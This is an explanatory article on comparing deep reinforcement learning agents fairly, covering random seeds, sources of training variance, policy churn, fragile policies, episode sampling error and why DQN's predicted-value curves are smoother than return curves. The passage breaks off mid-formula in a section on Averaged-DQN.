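# Comparing deep reinforcement learning agents fairly: random seeds, noisy episode returns and estimated action values

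## What exactly is compared when two deep reinforcement learning agents are compared?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to do this. Researchers mostly measure progress by training a new algorithm on standard tasks and reporting that it scores higher than an older one. These comparisons are difficult because the same algorithm trained twice can end with very different scores.

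### States, returns and action values

At each time step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$. The agent picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state. In an Atari game, the state is roughly the last few screen images, the action is a joystick move and the reward is the change in the game score. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one game. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

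The return is the total reward collected in one episode. Most learning algorithms work with a discounted version, in which later rewards count for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the episode and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1, often 0.99. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. An agent that needs 15 to 17 steps gets a discounted return of about 0.85, while one that wanders for 200 steps gets about 0.13, so discounting favours speed. However, published game scores are usually undiscounted totals, so researchers often judge an agent on a slightly different quantity from the one it learns to maximise.

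The action value, or $Q$, is the expected discounted return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\,\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over any randomness in the environment and the policy. The optimal action value $Q^*$ is the highest value any policy can reach from that state and action. An agent that knew $Q^*$ exactly could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest value.

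### How a deep Q-network learns

Q-learning estimates $Q^*$ from experience. It is based on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to satisfy this equation on seven Atari games, using only the screen images and rewards. They called it a deep Q-network (DQN). It takes the last four screen images as input and outputs an estimated action value for each possible action. Training repeats the following steps many times.

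1. The agent acts, mostly greedily. With a small probability $\epsilon$ it takes a random action, so that it keeps trying new things, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
2. The agent stores what happened (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory that holds the most recent million such transitions.
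3. The algorithm draws a small random batch from the memory, 32 transitions in the original work, and computes for each one a learning target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$. If the episode ended there, the target is just $r$.
4. It then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ slightly, to shrink the squared gap between $Q(s,a;\theta)$ and $y$.

The random draw matters because consecutive frames of a game are nearly alike, and because if the network trained only on its latest experience, its training data would change each time its preferred action changed. The symbol $\theta^-$ stands for the weights of a target network, an older copy of the main network that is updated only from time to time. It was added to DQN in the 2015 version. Without it, every adjustment of the main network's weights would also shift the target they are being trained to match. It also matters for comparisons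 that Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward by 1 and every negative reward by −1 during training, so the network's estimates are not in the units of the game score.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic), two other algorithms common in this literature, train a separate network for the policy instead of deriving it from the action values. PPO, a policy-gradient method, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. SAC, an actor-critic method, trains one network (the critic) to estimate action values and shifts the policy network (the actor) towards actions with higher estimates.

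### From training to a learning curve

A learning curve shows how well the policy performs at successive moments of training. To draw one, a researcher pauses training at regular intervals and saves the network's weights as a checkpoint. The saved policy then plays some episodes without learning, and the average of their returns is one point on the curve.

Evaluation details differ greatly between experiments. Mnih and colleagues computed each point by running the policy for 10,000 steps with $\epsilon$ at 0.05. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested their DQN agents every 250,000 steps, over 100 episodes, with no random actions. They had to start each episode from a different position because their Atari simulator was deterministic, and a greedy policy would have played the same game 100 times. Reveron-Fonseca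 (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, computed each point from one attempt on each of 32 small grid worlds, every 10,000 steps.

Separate test episodes are useful because the random exploratory actions an agent takes during training can lower the score of a good policy. *NFQ2.0* (2025) gives an example from the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. With about one random action every 20 steps, the pole regularly fell within 20-second training episodes, even under policies that kept it upright for several minutes once the random actions stopped.

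Some researchers nevertheless choose to score agents on their training returns. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) defines an agent's performance as the average return over all episodes of its training. This measure rewards fast learning and penalises serious mistakes during training, which is sensible for a robot that learns on the job. It differs from a score taken from the final checkpoint, and the two can rank the same algorithms differently.

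### Where chance enters

A run is one complete training of an agent from new initial weights. A computer's random number generator starts from an integer, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. "Ten seeds" in a paper therefore means ten independent runs, each with a different seed.

Nagarajan and colleagues identified five sources of randomness in training a DQN. They first wrote a version of the algorithm that controlled all five. Five runs on the game Breakout, each 20 million steps long, gave identical curves and the same final score of 146.7. To measure the effect of each source, they then trained five agents with only that source varying.

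| Source left to vary | What differs between runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | the random numbers in the untrained network | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Environment | whether the game repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one (25% chance) | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Exploration | when the agent acts at random, and how | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
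| Hardware | the rounding errors of the graphics processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Order of replayed data | which stored transitions each update uses | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |

The hardware row is surprising because nothing about the algorithm, the game or the seeds differed between those five runs. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from one execution to the next, and because it rounds at each addition, the order affects the last digits of the sum. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a tiny difference in the weights eventually changes one of the agent's actions, the agent then sees different states and stores different data, and the networks drift further apart. This feedback loop is absent in ordinary supervised learning, where the data set stays the same whatever the network does.

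With five runs per row, the ranking of the rows is uncertain. Nagarajan and colleagues could distinguish the effect of initial weights from that of the hardware only at a lenient 10% significance level, and could not distinguish it from the effect of exploration. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained pairs of agents on simulated robots. Both members of a pair had the same initial weights and early experience, and everything else was free to vary. The paired scores were barely correlated, so no starting point was consistently good or bad. This is compatible with Nagarajan and colleagues' results if any single source of randomness is enough to make runs diverge. Varying only the initial weights would then spread the results, while fixing only the initial weights would barely reduce the spread.

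Fixing every source of randomness does make training repeatable, at least on one machine. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained PPO five times with one seed to hover a simulated drone and got the same final return each time, 18.43, with identical weights at every checkpoint. With five different seeds, the final return averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. However, Nagarajan and colleagues got two different curves when they ran their fully controlled program on two computers with different graphics processors and software versions. Full control is impossible on a physical robot because no seed controls sensor delays, which *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) lists among the sources of randomness.

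Exact repeatability is useful for finding bugs and for checking someone else's result, but repeating a run exactly adds no evidence about the algorithm. The five identical drone runs therefore count as one result.

### A better policy or a better algorithm?

Suppose one trained agent averages 400 points and another 350. Saying that the first agent is better can mean that its trained policy plays better than the other's, or that its algorithm would again produce the better policy if somebody ran both algorithms afresh. Someone choosing which of the two agents to use needs to compare the policies. Most research papers aim to compare the algorithms, but often with evidence that only settles which policy is better.

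Patterson and colleagues use laboratory rats to explain the difference between an agent and an algorithm. An agent is like one rat in a maze, and an algorithm is like a subspecies. The agents an algorithm produces start with different weights and learn from different streams of data, much as rats differ from birth and through experience. Timing one rat, even over many trials, is not enough to judge its subspecies. In statistical terms, each training run is one draw from the algorithm's distribution of possible scores.

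When comparing two trained policies, playing more episodes reduces the uncertainty. A single frozen policy can score very differently from one episode to the next, as Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) found in *Let's Play Again* when they played 100 episodes with each of ten trained agents per algorithm and game. Extra episodes take little compute because they require no further training, and with enough of them one can estimate each policy's average score as precisely as one likes.

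More episodes do little for the algorithm question, and Bjorck and colleagues show why with a short calculation. Let $|R|$ be the number of runs and $|S|$ the number of test episodes per run. If the runs are independent, and the episodes within a run are too, the variance of the overall average score is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{alg}}}{|R|} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sample}}}{|R|\,|S|}$$

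where $\sigma^2_{\text{alg}}$ measures how much the true quality of the policies differs between runs, and $\sigma^2_{\text{sample}}$ how much the returns of one policy differ between episodes. The number of episodes appears only under the second term. On a task in which a simulated body learns to walk, with scores between 0 and 1,000, Bjorck and colleagues estimated the two variances at about 80,000 and 1,900. One run with ten test episodes then leaves a standard deviation of about 283 points in the estimate of the algorithm's average score. Raising the ten episodes to a thousand leaves it at 283. Ten runs with ten episodes each bring it down to about 90.

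On a reaching task in the same study, by contrast, the variance between episodes was five times the variance between runs. Even so, going from ten to 100 episodes per run would have reduced the standard deviation by less than a fifth.

Comparing algorithms using a single run of each can be very misleading when some runs fail outright. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO 100 times on a pendulum swing-up task, and about 30% of the runs failed. If PPO were compared with itself on this task using one run per side, the chance that exactly one run would fail is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7$, or 42%. Each of those comparisons would show a large gap between two identical algorithms. Running more test episodes would not reveal the mistake, because the two trained policies really do perform differently.

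Researchers do not always follow this reasoning. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 of the 66 papers it examined discussed neither multiple runs nor variance, and only 22 combined multiple runs with an analysis of the variance.

Even many runs support a claim only about an algorithm with the settings used in those runs. These settings, or hyperparameters, include the learning rate and the size of the replay memory. Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm with all its settings fixed a "fully-specified algorithm". If a new method beats DQN at one learning rate, that result alone doesn't show that it would beat DQN at another.

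## Why do episode returns jump about during training?

The learning curve of a single run is rarely smooth. *For SALE* (2023) trained TD3, an actor-critic algorithm closely related to SAC, for 5 million steps and tested it every 5,000 steps on ten episodes. After any given test, there was about a 30% chance that one or more of the next ten tests would be at least 50% worse. Published curves usually hide such drops because each point averages about ten seeds and ten successive tests.

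Episode returns may jump because the policy has become better or worse, or because it has stayed about the same but was lucky or unlucky in the few episodes that produced its score.

### From a small weight change to a different return

Mnih and colleagues plotted DQN's average return during training on Breakout and Seaquest. Both curves were so noisy that the algorithm did not seem to be making steady progress. They attributed the noise to small changes in a policy's weights, which can greatly change the distribution of states the policy visits.

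A formula shows why this matters. Let $n^{\pi}(s)$ be the average number of times policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ in an episode, and $r(s,a)$ the average reward for taking action $a$ there. The expected return is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s} n^{\pi}(s)\, r(s, \pi(s))$$

A change in the network's weights affects the actions $\pi(s)$ the agent takes, and therefore how often it visits each state, $n^{\pi}(s)$. One different action early in an episode can change every state that follows.

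In an agent that acts on its action values, as DQN does, the chain runs as follows.

1. A learning update shifts the predicted values of all states a little, because all states share the same weights.
2. In some state, the two best actions have nearly equal predicted values, and the shift reverses their order.
3. The greedy policy looks only at which value is highest, so in that state it switches completely from one action to the other.
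4. The new action leads to a different next state, and the rest of the episode takes a different course.
5. The return adds up rewards over the whole episode, so it can change by a large amount.

Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a 20-cell corridor and can move left or right. Reaching cell 20 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving left in cell 10 ends the episode with a reward of 0. In every other cell, moving left takes the agent back one cell. The network correctly prefers moving right everywhere, but only narrowly in cell 10, and then one update changes its predictions there.

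| | Predicted value of right in cell 10 | Predicted value of left in cell 10 | Greedy action | Return | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.80 | 0.79 | right | 1 | 1 to 20 |
| After the update | 0.795 | 0.800 | left | 0 | 1 to 10 |

Neither prediction changed by more than 0.01, but the return fell from 1 to 0. As long as the two predictions stay in their new order, the greedy policy never visits cells 11 to 20. The highest predicted value in cell 10 is 0.80 both before and after the change, which is one reason the predicted-value curve, covered in the next section, can stay steady while the return falls sharply.

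Random actions during testing barely reduce the drop in return. If the agent acts at random in 5% of steps, it takes the opposite of its greedy action in about 2.5% of all steps, and its average return still drops from about 0.97 to about 0.02.

The example also shows why returns often recover. Moving left in cell 10 is worth 0, not the predicted 0.79, but an agent that nearly always moves right there collects little data to correct the error. After the flip, it moves left in almost every episode and stores transitions with a reward of 0. Training on these lowers the estimated value of moving left until moving right has the higher estimate again, and the return jumps back to 1.

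### How often the greedy action changes

Close calls like the one in cell 10 are very common. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much one update changes the greedy policy. When the target network was exactly one update behind the main network, they ran both on states from the replay memory and counted the states in which the highest-valued action differed.

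Schaul and colleagues measured how often a single update changes the greedy action in two agents, using 15 Atari games and three seeds per game. DoubleDQN is a refinement of DQN. R2D2 is a larger agent whose network has a memory, and it gathers experience with 192 parallel copies of itself. A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. Schaul and colleagues round this to 10% and call it policy churn.

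Practitioners typically expected the policy to change much more slowly. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, and answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000. At the measured rate, an agent that makes 10 million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in the average state.

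Each DoubleDQN update uses only 32 transitions, so most of the affected states were not in the batch. To find out why they change anyway, Schaul and colleagues ruled out several explanations:

- Many Atari games have joystick moves that do the same thing, so flips between them would be harmless. However, most flips were not between equivalent actions, and giving agents more redundant actions hardly affected the churn.
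- The agent's changing behaviour also changes its training data. When the researchers continued training on data from a fixed policy, the churn remained.
- The learning targets move as the network changes. Training on the returns actually observed, which removes this effect, left the churn at a similar level.

Churn fell sharply when the researchers froze part of the network and trained only a linear function on top. It also fell with advantage learning, a method that artificially lowers the values of all actions except the best one. This widens the gap between the best action and the runner-up, so the result supports the mechanism in the corridor example. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn requires both noisy updates and a deep network, in which an update for a few states affects all the others.

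Most of this churn doesn't affect the return. On Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed per update after the agent's score had stopped changing. In many states the choice of action makes no difference, for example when a character is falling and the joystick has no effect. Schaul and colleagues also studied Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Late in training, the changes were concentrated in states where several actions were equally good, and changes in the critical states became rarer. Even at a 10% churn rate, therefore, most changes are switches between actions with nearly equal estimated values, though occasionally a switch affects the return a great deal.

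Removing all churn might smooth the curve but make the agent worse. Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN without random exploration after the first 2% of training, and it still did well in many games because the changing greedy policy varied its actions enough. When they also made the agent act with its rarely updated target network, which removes most of the churn from its behaviour, performance collapsed in most games.

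### What one update does to the return

The greedy action can flip only when an agent chooses from a list of separate actions. A simulated robot instead chooses continuous quantities, such as the force at each joint. A small change to the network's weights alters these forces only slightly, so we might expect the robot's return to be steadier.

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much a single learning update changes a policy's return on simulated walking and running robots. They trained TD3, SAC and PPO with 20 seeds each and saved ten checkpoints per run, which gave 600 policies. They made 1,000 copies of each policy and applied one update to each copy, using a different random batch of data each time. They then ran each updated copy for one episode of up to 1,000 steps. The simulator, the policy and the starting position were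 all deterministic, so one episode measured each copy's return exactly, and any spread among the 1,000 returns came from the updates.

The return after an update often varied widely. Rahn and colleagues counted how many updates left the return below half of its most common value. For many policies this happened at least occasionally, and for the most fragile ones it happened after roughly one update in ten. Two policies with the same average return could differ greatly in how often it happened. In one pair of policies trained with SAC to control a hopping robot, the stable policy hopped upright, while the fragile one used a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update.

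Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing copies of the same TD3 policy step by step to see how the failures happened. In nearly every pair, the two robots collected rewards at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. The two-legged walker fell, which ended the episode. The running robot "halfcheetah" got stuck in a position that earned almost nothing, although it sometimes recovered. As at cell 10 in the corridor, a tiny difference in behaviour at one moment cuts off later rewards.

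They also ran a smaller check on four Atari games, with five PPO runs per game. Single updates again produced a wide range of returns, but the distributions had different shapes and often lacked the robots' pattern of many good returns and a few very poor ones.

A related experiment suggests that a good policy usually lies close to a bad one. Rahn and colleagues tested networks whose weights were a mixture of two policies' weights. The average return almost never collapsed between two policies from the same run, even when the checkpoints were hundreds of thousands of updates apart, but it often collapsed between policies from different runs. This fits the quick recoveries in learning curves, because a bad update does not move the run into a wide region of bad policies.

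Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, looked at larger steps. They trained PPO agents on 27 common tasks and plotted how the average return changes as the weights move away from a trained policy. Some plots followed the policy gradient, the direction in which a policy-gradient algorithm tries to improve the policy, which they estimated from a million steps of experience. In almost every task, these plots occasionally showed what they call cliffs, where the return stays level or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. Each point averages at least 200,000 steps of play, so in most tasks the drops are too large to be due to chance.

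They then tested whether cliffs hurt training. They picked 12 checkpoints on cliffs, where the return fell by at least half within a short distance, and 12 others. They trained from each checkpoint with A2C, an older policy-gradient method, and with PPO, which limits how far an update can change the action probabilities. They measured the average return over 1,000 episodes before and after a few updates, and repeated this ten times per checkpoint with each of eight combinations of settings. With A2C, the return fell by 0.3% to 8.5% at the cliff checkpoints under all eight combinations, and rose at the other checkpoints under seven. With PPO, it changed by at most 0.4% in either direction.

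This shows that cliffs can hurt A2C, but it is weaker evidence that PPO handles them well. PPO hardly gained anything on the ordinary checkpoints either, so its parameters may have moved very little. Sullivan and colleagues also did not tune their settings for these tests, and they say their results don't show how often cliffs matter in normal training.

### Why tiny differences can grow

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) uses chaos to explain mathematically why returns jump about in continuous control. In some physical systems, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different futures.

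Suppose a weight change makes two trajectories differ by a tiny amount $\delta$ at the start, and that the gap grows like $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after $t$ steps. The number $\lambda$, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. The discounted return weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The difference at step $t$ therefore adds roughly

$$\gamma^{t}\,\delta\, e^{\lambda t} = \delta\, e^{(\lambda + \ln \gamma)\,t}$$

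to the difference in return. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $-\ln\gamma$, discounting wins. The terms shrink, and the total difference is proportional to $\delta$, so a small weight change has a small effect.

If $\lambda$ is larger than $-\ln\gamma$, the terms grow until the two trajectories have nothing in common. That takes about $T = \ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. The rewards after step $T$ can then differ completely, and their weight in the return is about

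$$\gamma^{T} = \delta^{\,-\ln\gamma/\lambda}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold $-\ln\gamma$ is about 0.01. If the gap grows by about 10% per step ($\lambda = 0.1$), an initial difference of one millionth takes about 138 steps to grow to full size, when $\gamma^{T}$ is still about 0.25. A change of one part in a million could therefore alter up to about a quarter of the discounted total. A curve this rough has no well-defined slope, and Wang and colleagues show that it can be a fractal, which stays jagged however far one zooms in. This is a serious problem for policy-gradient methods, which estimate that slope.

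They tested the idea on three simulated tasks by changing the weights in very small steps and plotting the discounted return at each step. For an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the curve was nearly straight. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known to be chaotic, the curve became rougher as $\gamma$ rose and was jagged at 0.99. For a hopping robot, the curve was nearly straight at $\gamma = 0.8$ and also became rougher as $\gamma$ rose.

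The theory has limits as an explanation of learning curves. The formula gives the largest possible change, but the actual change depends on the rewards. For example, if every state earns the same reward, the return never changes. Wang and colleagues also used randomly chosen weights, so their tests don't show that the weights of trained agents lie in jagged regions. Their result also concerns episodes that never end. When an episode has a fixed number of steps and the physics is smooth, the return is smooth too, but it can still be so steep that a single update changes it sharply. Researchers also usually report undiscounted returns, which count differences late in an episode in full.

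### Can training avoid fragile policies?

If some policies are more fragile than others, an algorithm could try to avoid them. Before accepting an update, Rahn and colleagues' program estimated what further updates would do to the new policy, and rejected the update if the worst outcomes had become noticeably worse. After only 40 updates, this made existing TD3 policies less fragile than ordinary training did. However, the method takes a lot of computation because the program must test many updated copies of the policy at every step.

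In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) looked for a method that needs less computation. They changed PPO's critic to predict a distribution of possible returns instead of an average. They then penalised actions in states where that distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely. On four simulated robots with ten seeds each, they measured the standard deviation of the returns that follow a single update, where a lower value means a steadier policy.

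| Robot | Ordinary PPO | PPO with rejected updates | PPO with the heavy-tail penalty | Correlation between the critic's predictions and returns after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 | 0.20 |
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 | 0.49 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 | 0.50 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 | 0.74 |

The penalty cut the spread by about three quarters on Walker2D and Hopper, with similar final returns, but increased it by more than half on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps where the critic's predictions track the real returns poorly (last column). This is plausible but depends heavily on HalfCheetah, the only one of the four robots where the correlation was high and the penalty failed.

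Another option is to train for robustness from the start. Evolution strategies test many randomly perturbed copies of a network and move the weights towards the copies that scored well, so they favour policies that still score well when their weights change slightly. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, measured how far they could perturb a trained policy's weights before half of the perturbed copies failed the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated larger perturbations than those trained with PPO in every setting. PPO's policies were as fragile when perturbed in the direction of PPO's own updates as they were in random directions.

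On HalfCheetah, the reinforcement learning methods reached higher returns than the more robust evolution strategies. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that good solutions there are finely tuned, and that evolution strategies smooth over them. Their tasks also changed repeatedly during training, which damaged PPO's ability to learn, so the difference in robustness may be smaller in ordinary training on one task.

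Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to agents built on large language models. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) formally defines its goal as a policy whose return under perturbation rarely falls more than a chosen amount below its average. At each step, the method picks the best new policy among those with a small enough probability of getting worse. Its convergence proof assumes that the starting policy's return already varies little.

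### Telling a changed policy from too few episodes

The other cause of jumps is sampling error. Even with frozen weights, returns differ between episodes because of random starting positions, random events in the environment and random actions. If one episode's return has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $N$ independent episodes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the error takes four times as many episodes.

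How much this matters depends on the task. For each task, Sullivan and colleagues recorded how much episode returns varied at fixed weights, averaged over all the policies they plotted. The last two columns of this table show the results of applying the formula to their figures.

| Task | Standard deviation of one episode, as a share of the mean | Standard error with 10 episodes | Episodes needed for a 10% standard error |
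|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 18% | 6% | 4 |
| CartPole | 38% | 12% | 15 |
| Space Invaders | 50% | 16% | 26 |
| Breakout | 119% | 38% | 143 |
| Q*bert | 184% | 58% | 340 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 560% | 177% | about 3,100 |

Many of these policies were perturbed copies that played badly, and their low average scores inflate the percentages, so a well-trained agent's returns may vary less in relative terms. Even so, a ten-episode score on Breakout could easily change by a third while the policy stays the same.

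*ReForge* (2026) measured sampling error directly by repeatedly scoring one fully trained policy that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. It used ten evaluation seeds for each number of episodes. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.065 with 512 episodes and 0.016 with 16,384, a reduction by a factor of about 4, compared with the 5.7 predicted by the formula. This gap is unsurprising because a standard deviation estimated from ten repeats is itself uncertain by about a quarter. *ReForge* settled on 8,192 episodes for every evaluation.

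The same method shows whether a particular jump is real. Suppose one checkpoint averages 120 points over ten episodes and the next averages 80, and that single episodes have a standard deviation of 50. The standard error of the difference is

$$50 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 22$$

so a gap of 40 points could be luck. A researcher can load both checkpoints and play 1,000 new episodes with each, which reduces the standard error to about 2. If the averages come out at 101 and 99, the drop was sampling error. If they come out at 118 and 82, the policy really got worse. The episodes must be new ones, because someone who picks out the largest drop on a curve will tend to pick a checkpoint that was unlucky the first time.

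Playing more episodes at each checkpoint reduces only sampling error. In the corridor, the greedy policy after the bad update scores 0 in every episode, so a thousand episodes give the same average as one, even though the checkpoint before it would have scored 1. To learn how often a run passes through such short-lived bad policies, a researcher has to test more checkpoints. Differences between seeds add further variance, and a later section divides the total between these sources.

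The spread of a frozen policy's returns is also worth reporting in its own right. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) point out in *Beyond Expected Return* that policies with the same average return can behave very differently. For example, a policy that always scores 50 has the same average as one that scores 0 or 100 with equal probability, but someone controlling a real machine may strongly prefer the steady one.

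Few published learning curves separate sampling error from changes in the policy. The 30% figure for TD3 at the start of this section includes both, because each score came from ten episodes and the policy had gone through thousands of updates between tests. The noisy Atari curves of Mnih and colleagues also include both. Each point came from 10,000 steps of play, and a policy that survives longer completes fewer episodes in that time, so sampling error may have grown as their agents improved. Their explanation that small weight changes alter the states a policy visits is well supported by the later experiments, but we can't tell from their curves how much of the noise it accounts for.

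## What does a curve of estimated action values show, and why is it smoother?

Because their return curves were so noisy, Mnih and colleagues also plotted how much reward the network predicted the agent could collect. At each point on this curve, they took the highest action value the network predicted in each of a set of states and averaged these values. The predicted-value curve rose far more steadily during training than the return curve.

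### How to compute the curve

The procedure in the 2013 paper had three steps.

1. Before training, a policy that chose actions at random played the game, and the researchers kept a set of the states it visited.
2. At intervals during training, they fed each of these states to the current network, which outputs one predicted value per action, and kept the highest.
3. They averaged these highest values over the whole set, which gave one point on the curve.

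For states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and network weights $\theta$, each point is

$$\bar{V}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_a Q(s_i, a; \theta)$$

Only $\theta$ changes from one point to the next. The paper doesn't give $N$.

The two curves differ in almost every respect.

| | Return curve | Predicted-value curve |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each point | 10,000 steps of play with 5% random actions | network outputs, with no play |
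| States involved | those the current policy reaches | the same saved states every time |
| Quantity | total game score per episode | discounted sum of rewards cut to +1 or −1 |
| Status | a measurement of what the agent collected | a prediction by the network under test |

A rise in the curve from 5 to 10 doesn't mean that the game score doubled. If positive rewards are clipped to 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that earns one positive reward every ten decisions has an action value of about 10, whether each reward is worth 1 point in the game or 200.

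### What the DQN papers showed

On Breakout and Seaquest, the predicted values rose much more smoothly than the returns. Mnih and colleagues reported similarly smooth curves for the other five games, and no divergence (predictions growing without limit) in any experiment. Earlier researchers had shown that Q-learning could diverge when combined with nonlinear functions such as neural networks, and most later work had kept to linear functions. It was therefore still unclear whether large networks could be trained stably with Q-learning, and Mnih and colleagues concluded from their results that their method could do so.

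The paper mentions no repeated runs. Its curves support the claim that learning proceeded steadily within the plotted runs, but they don't show how much a run with another seed would have differed. Two runs can both produce smooth curves that end at different values.

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tracked both measures again, this time showing Space Invaders and Seaquest. Each score now came from 520,000 frames of play, or 130,000 decisions at four frames each. They again averaged the predicted values over a held-out set of states and presented the two curves as evidence of stable training. They described one network per game, and the spread they reported for final scores was across 30 test episodes, so this paper doesn't show the variation between runs either.

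Later researchers changed the set of states. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) averaged the highest predicted action value in each state their agents visited during test phases of 125,000 steps. They trained with six seeds and plotted the median and the spread across runs. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) and *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) also take their predictions from test episodes. Because the agent plays on from these states, researchers can compare each prediction with the discounted return that followed. But the curve can now move when the agent reaches different states, even if the network's prediction for every state stays the same.

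### Why the curve is smoother than the return

Changes in which states the policy visits cannot move the curve, because it is computed on a fixed set of states. This removes a large source of variation, since predicted values differ greatly between states. In a 30-frame stretch of Seaquest, Mnih and colleagues saw the predicted value jump when an enemy appeared, peak as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fall back once the enemy was gone. An average over visited states would rise and fall with the number of enemies the agent happened to meet.

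The curve also has no sampling error from play. Each point on a return curve depends partly on luck in the episodes that produced it. The predicted values come from feeding a fixed set of inputs through the network, and repeating this with the same weights gives the same answer, apart from rounding.

Averaging over many states smooths the curve further because increases in some states offset decreases in others. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, compared networks up to 50 updates apart while training TD3 and SAC on simulated robots. The average size of the changes in predicted value grew with the number of updates between the networks. The average signed change, in which increases and decreases cancel, fluctuated above and below zero.

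The remaining reason is mathematical. The highest value in a state cannot change by more than the largest change in any single action's value. For two sets of predictions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, let $a_1$ be the best action under $Q_1$. Then

$$\max_a Q_1(s,a) - \max_a Q_2(s,a) \;\le\; Q_1(s,a_1) - Q_2(s,a_1) \;\le\; \max_a \left|Q_1(s,a) - Q_2(s,a)\right|$$

The first step holds because $\max_a Q_2(s,a)$ is at least $Q_2(s,a_1)$. Swapping $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ gives the same bound on the difference in the other direction, which completes the proof. The bound also holds for the average, so if no prediction for the saved states changes by more than 0.01, the curve moves by at most 0.01.

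Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, call an operation with this property a non-expansion and show that some ways of summarising action values lack it. One is the Boltzmann softmax, a weighted average that gives higher-valued actions exponentially more weight. Changing the values also changes the weights, so the average can change by more than any of the values did. In a small example with two states, a learning algorithm that used this average never reached stable values.

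No such bound exists for the choice of the best action. The function that returns the best action is discontinuous, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes, so an arbitrarily small change in the values can change which action it returns. Policy churn, described in the previous section, can therefore occur while the curve stays smooth. Tang and Berseth also trained DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with six seeds. When they compared networks up to 20 updates apart, the share of states with a different greedy action rose to over 20%.

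The bound doesn't guarantee a smooth curve, because the predictions themselves could move a lot. Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, analysed a simplified model in which the agent passes through a chain of states and every round of fitting adds an independent error to each prediction. Each state's learning target contains the prediction for the next state, so errors travel back along the chain. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the prediction for the first of $M$ states is

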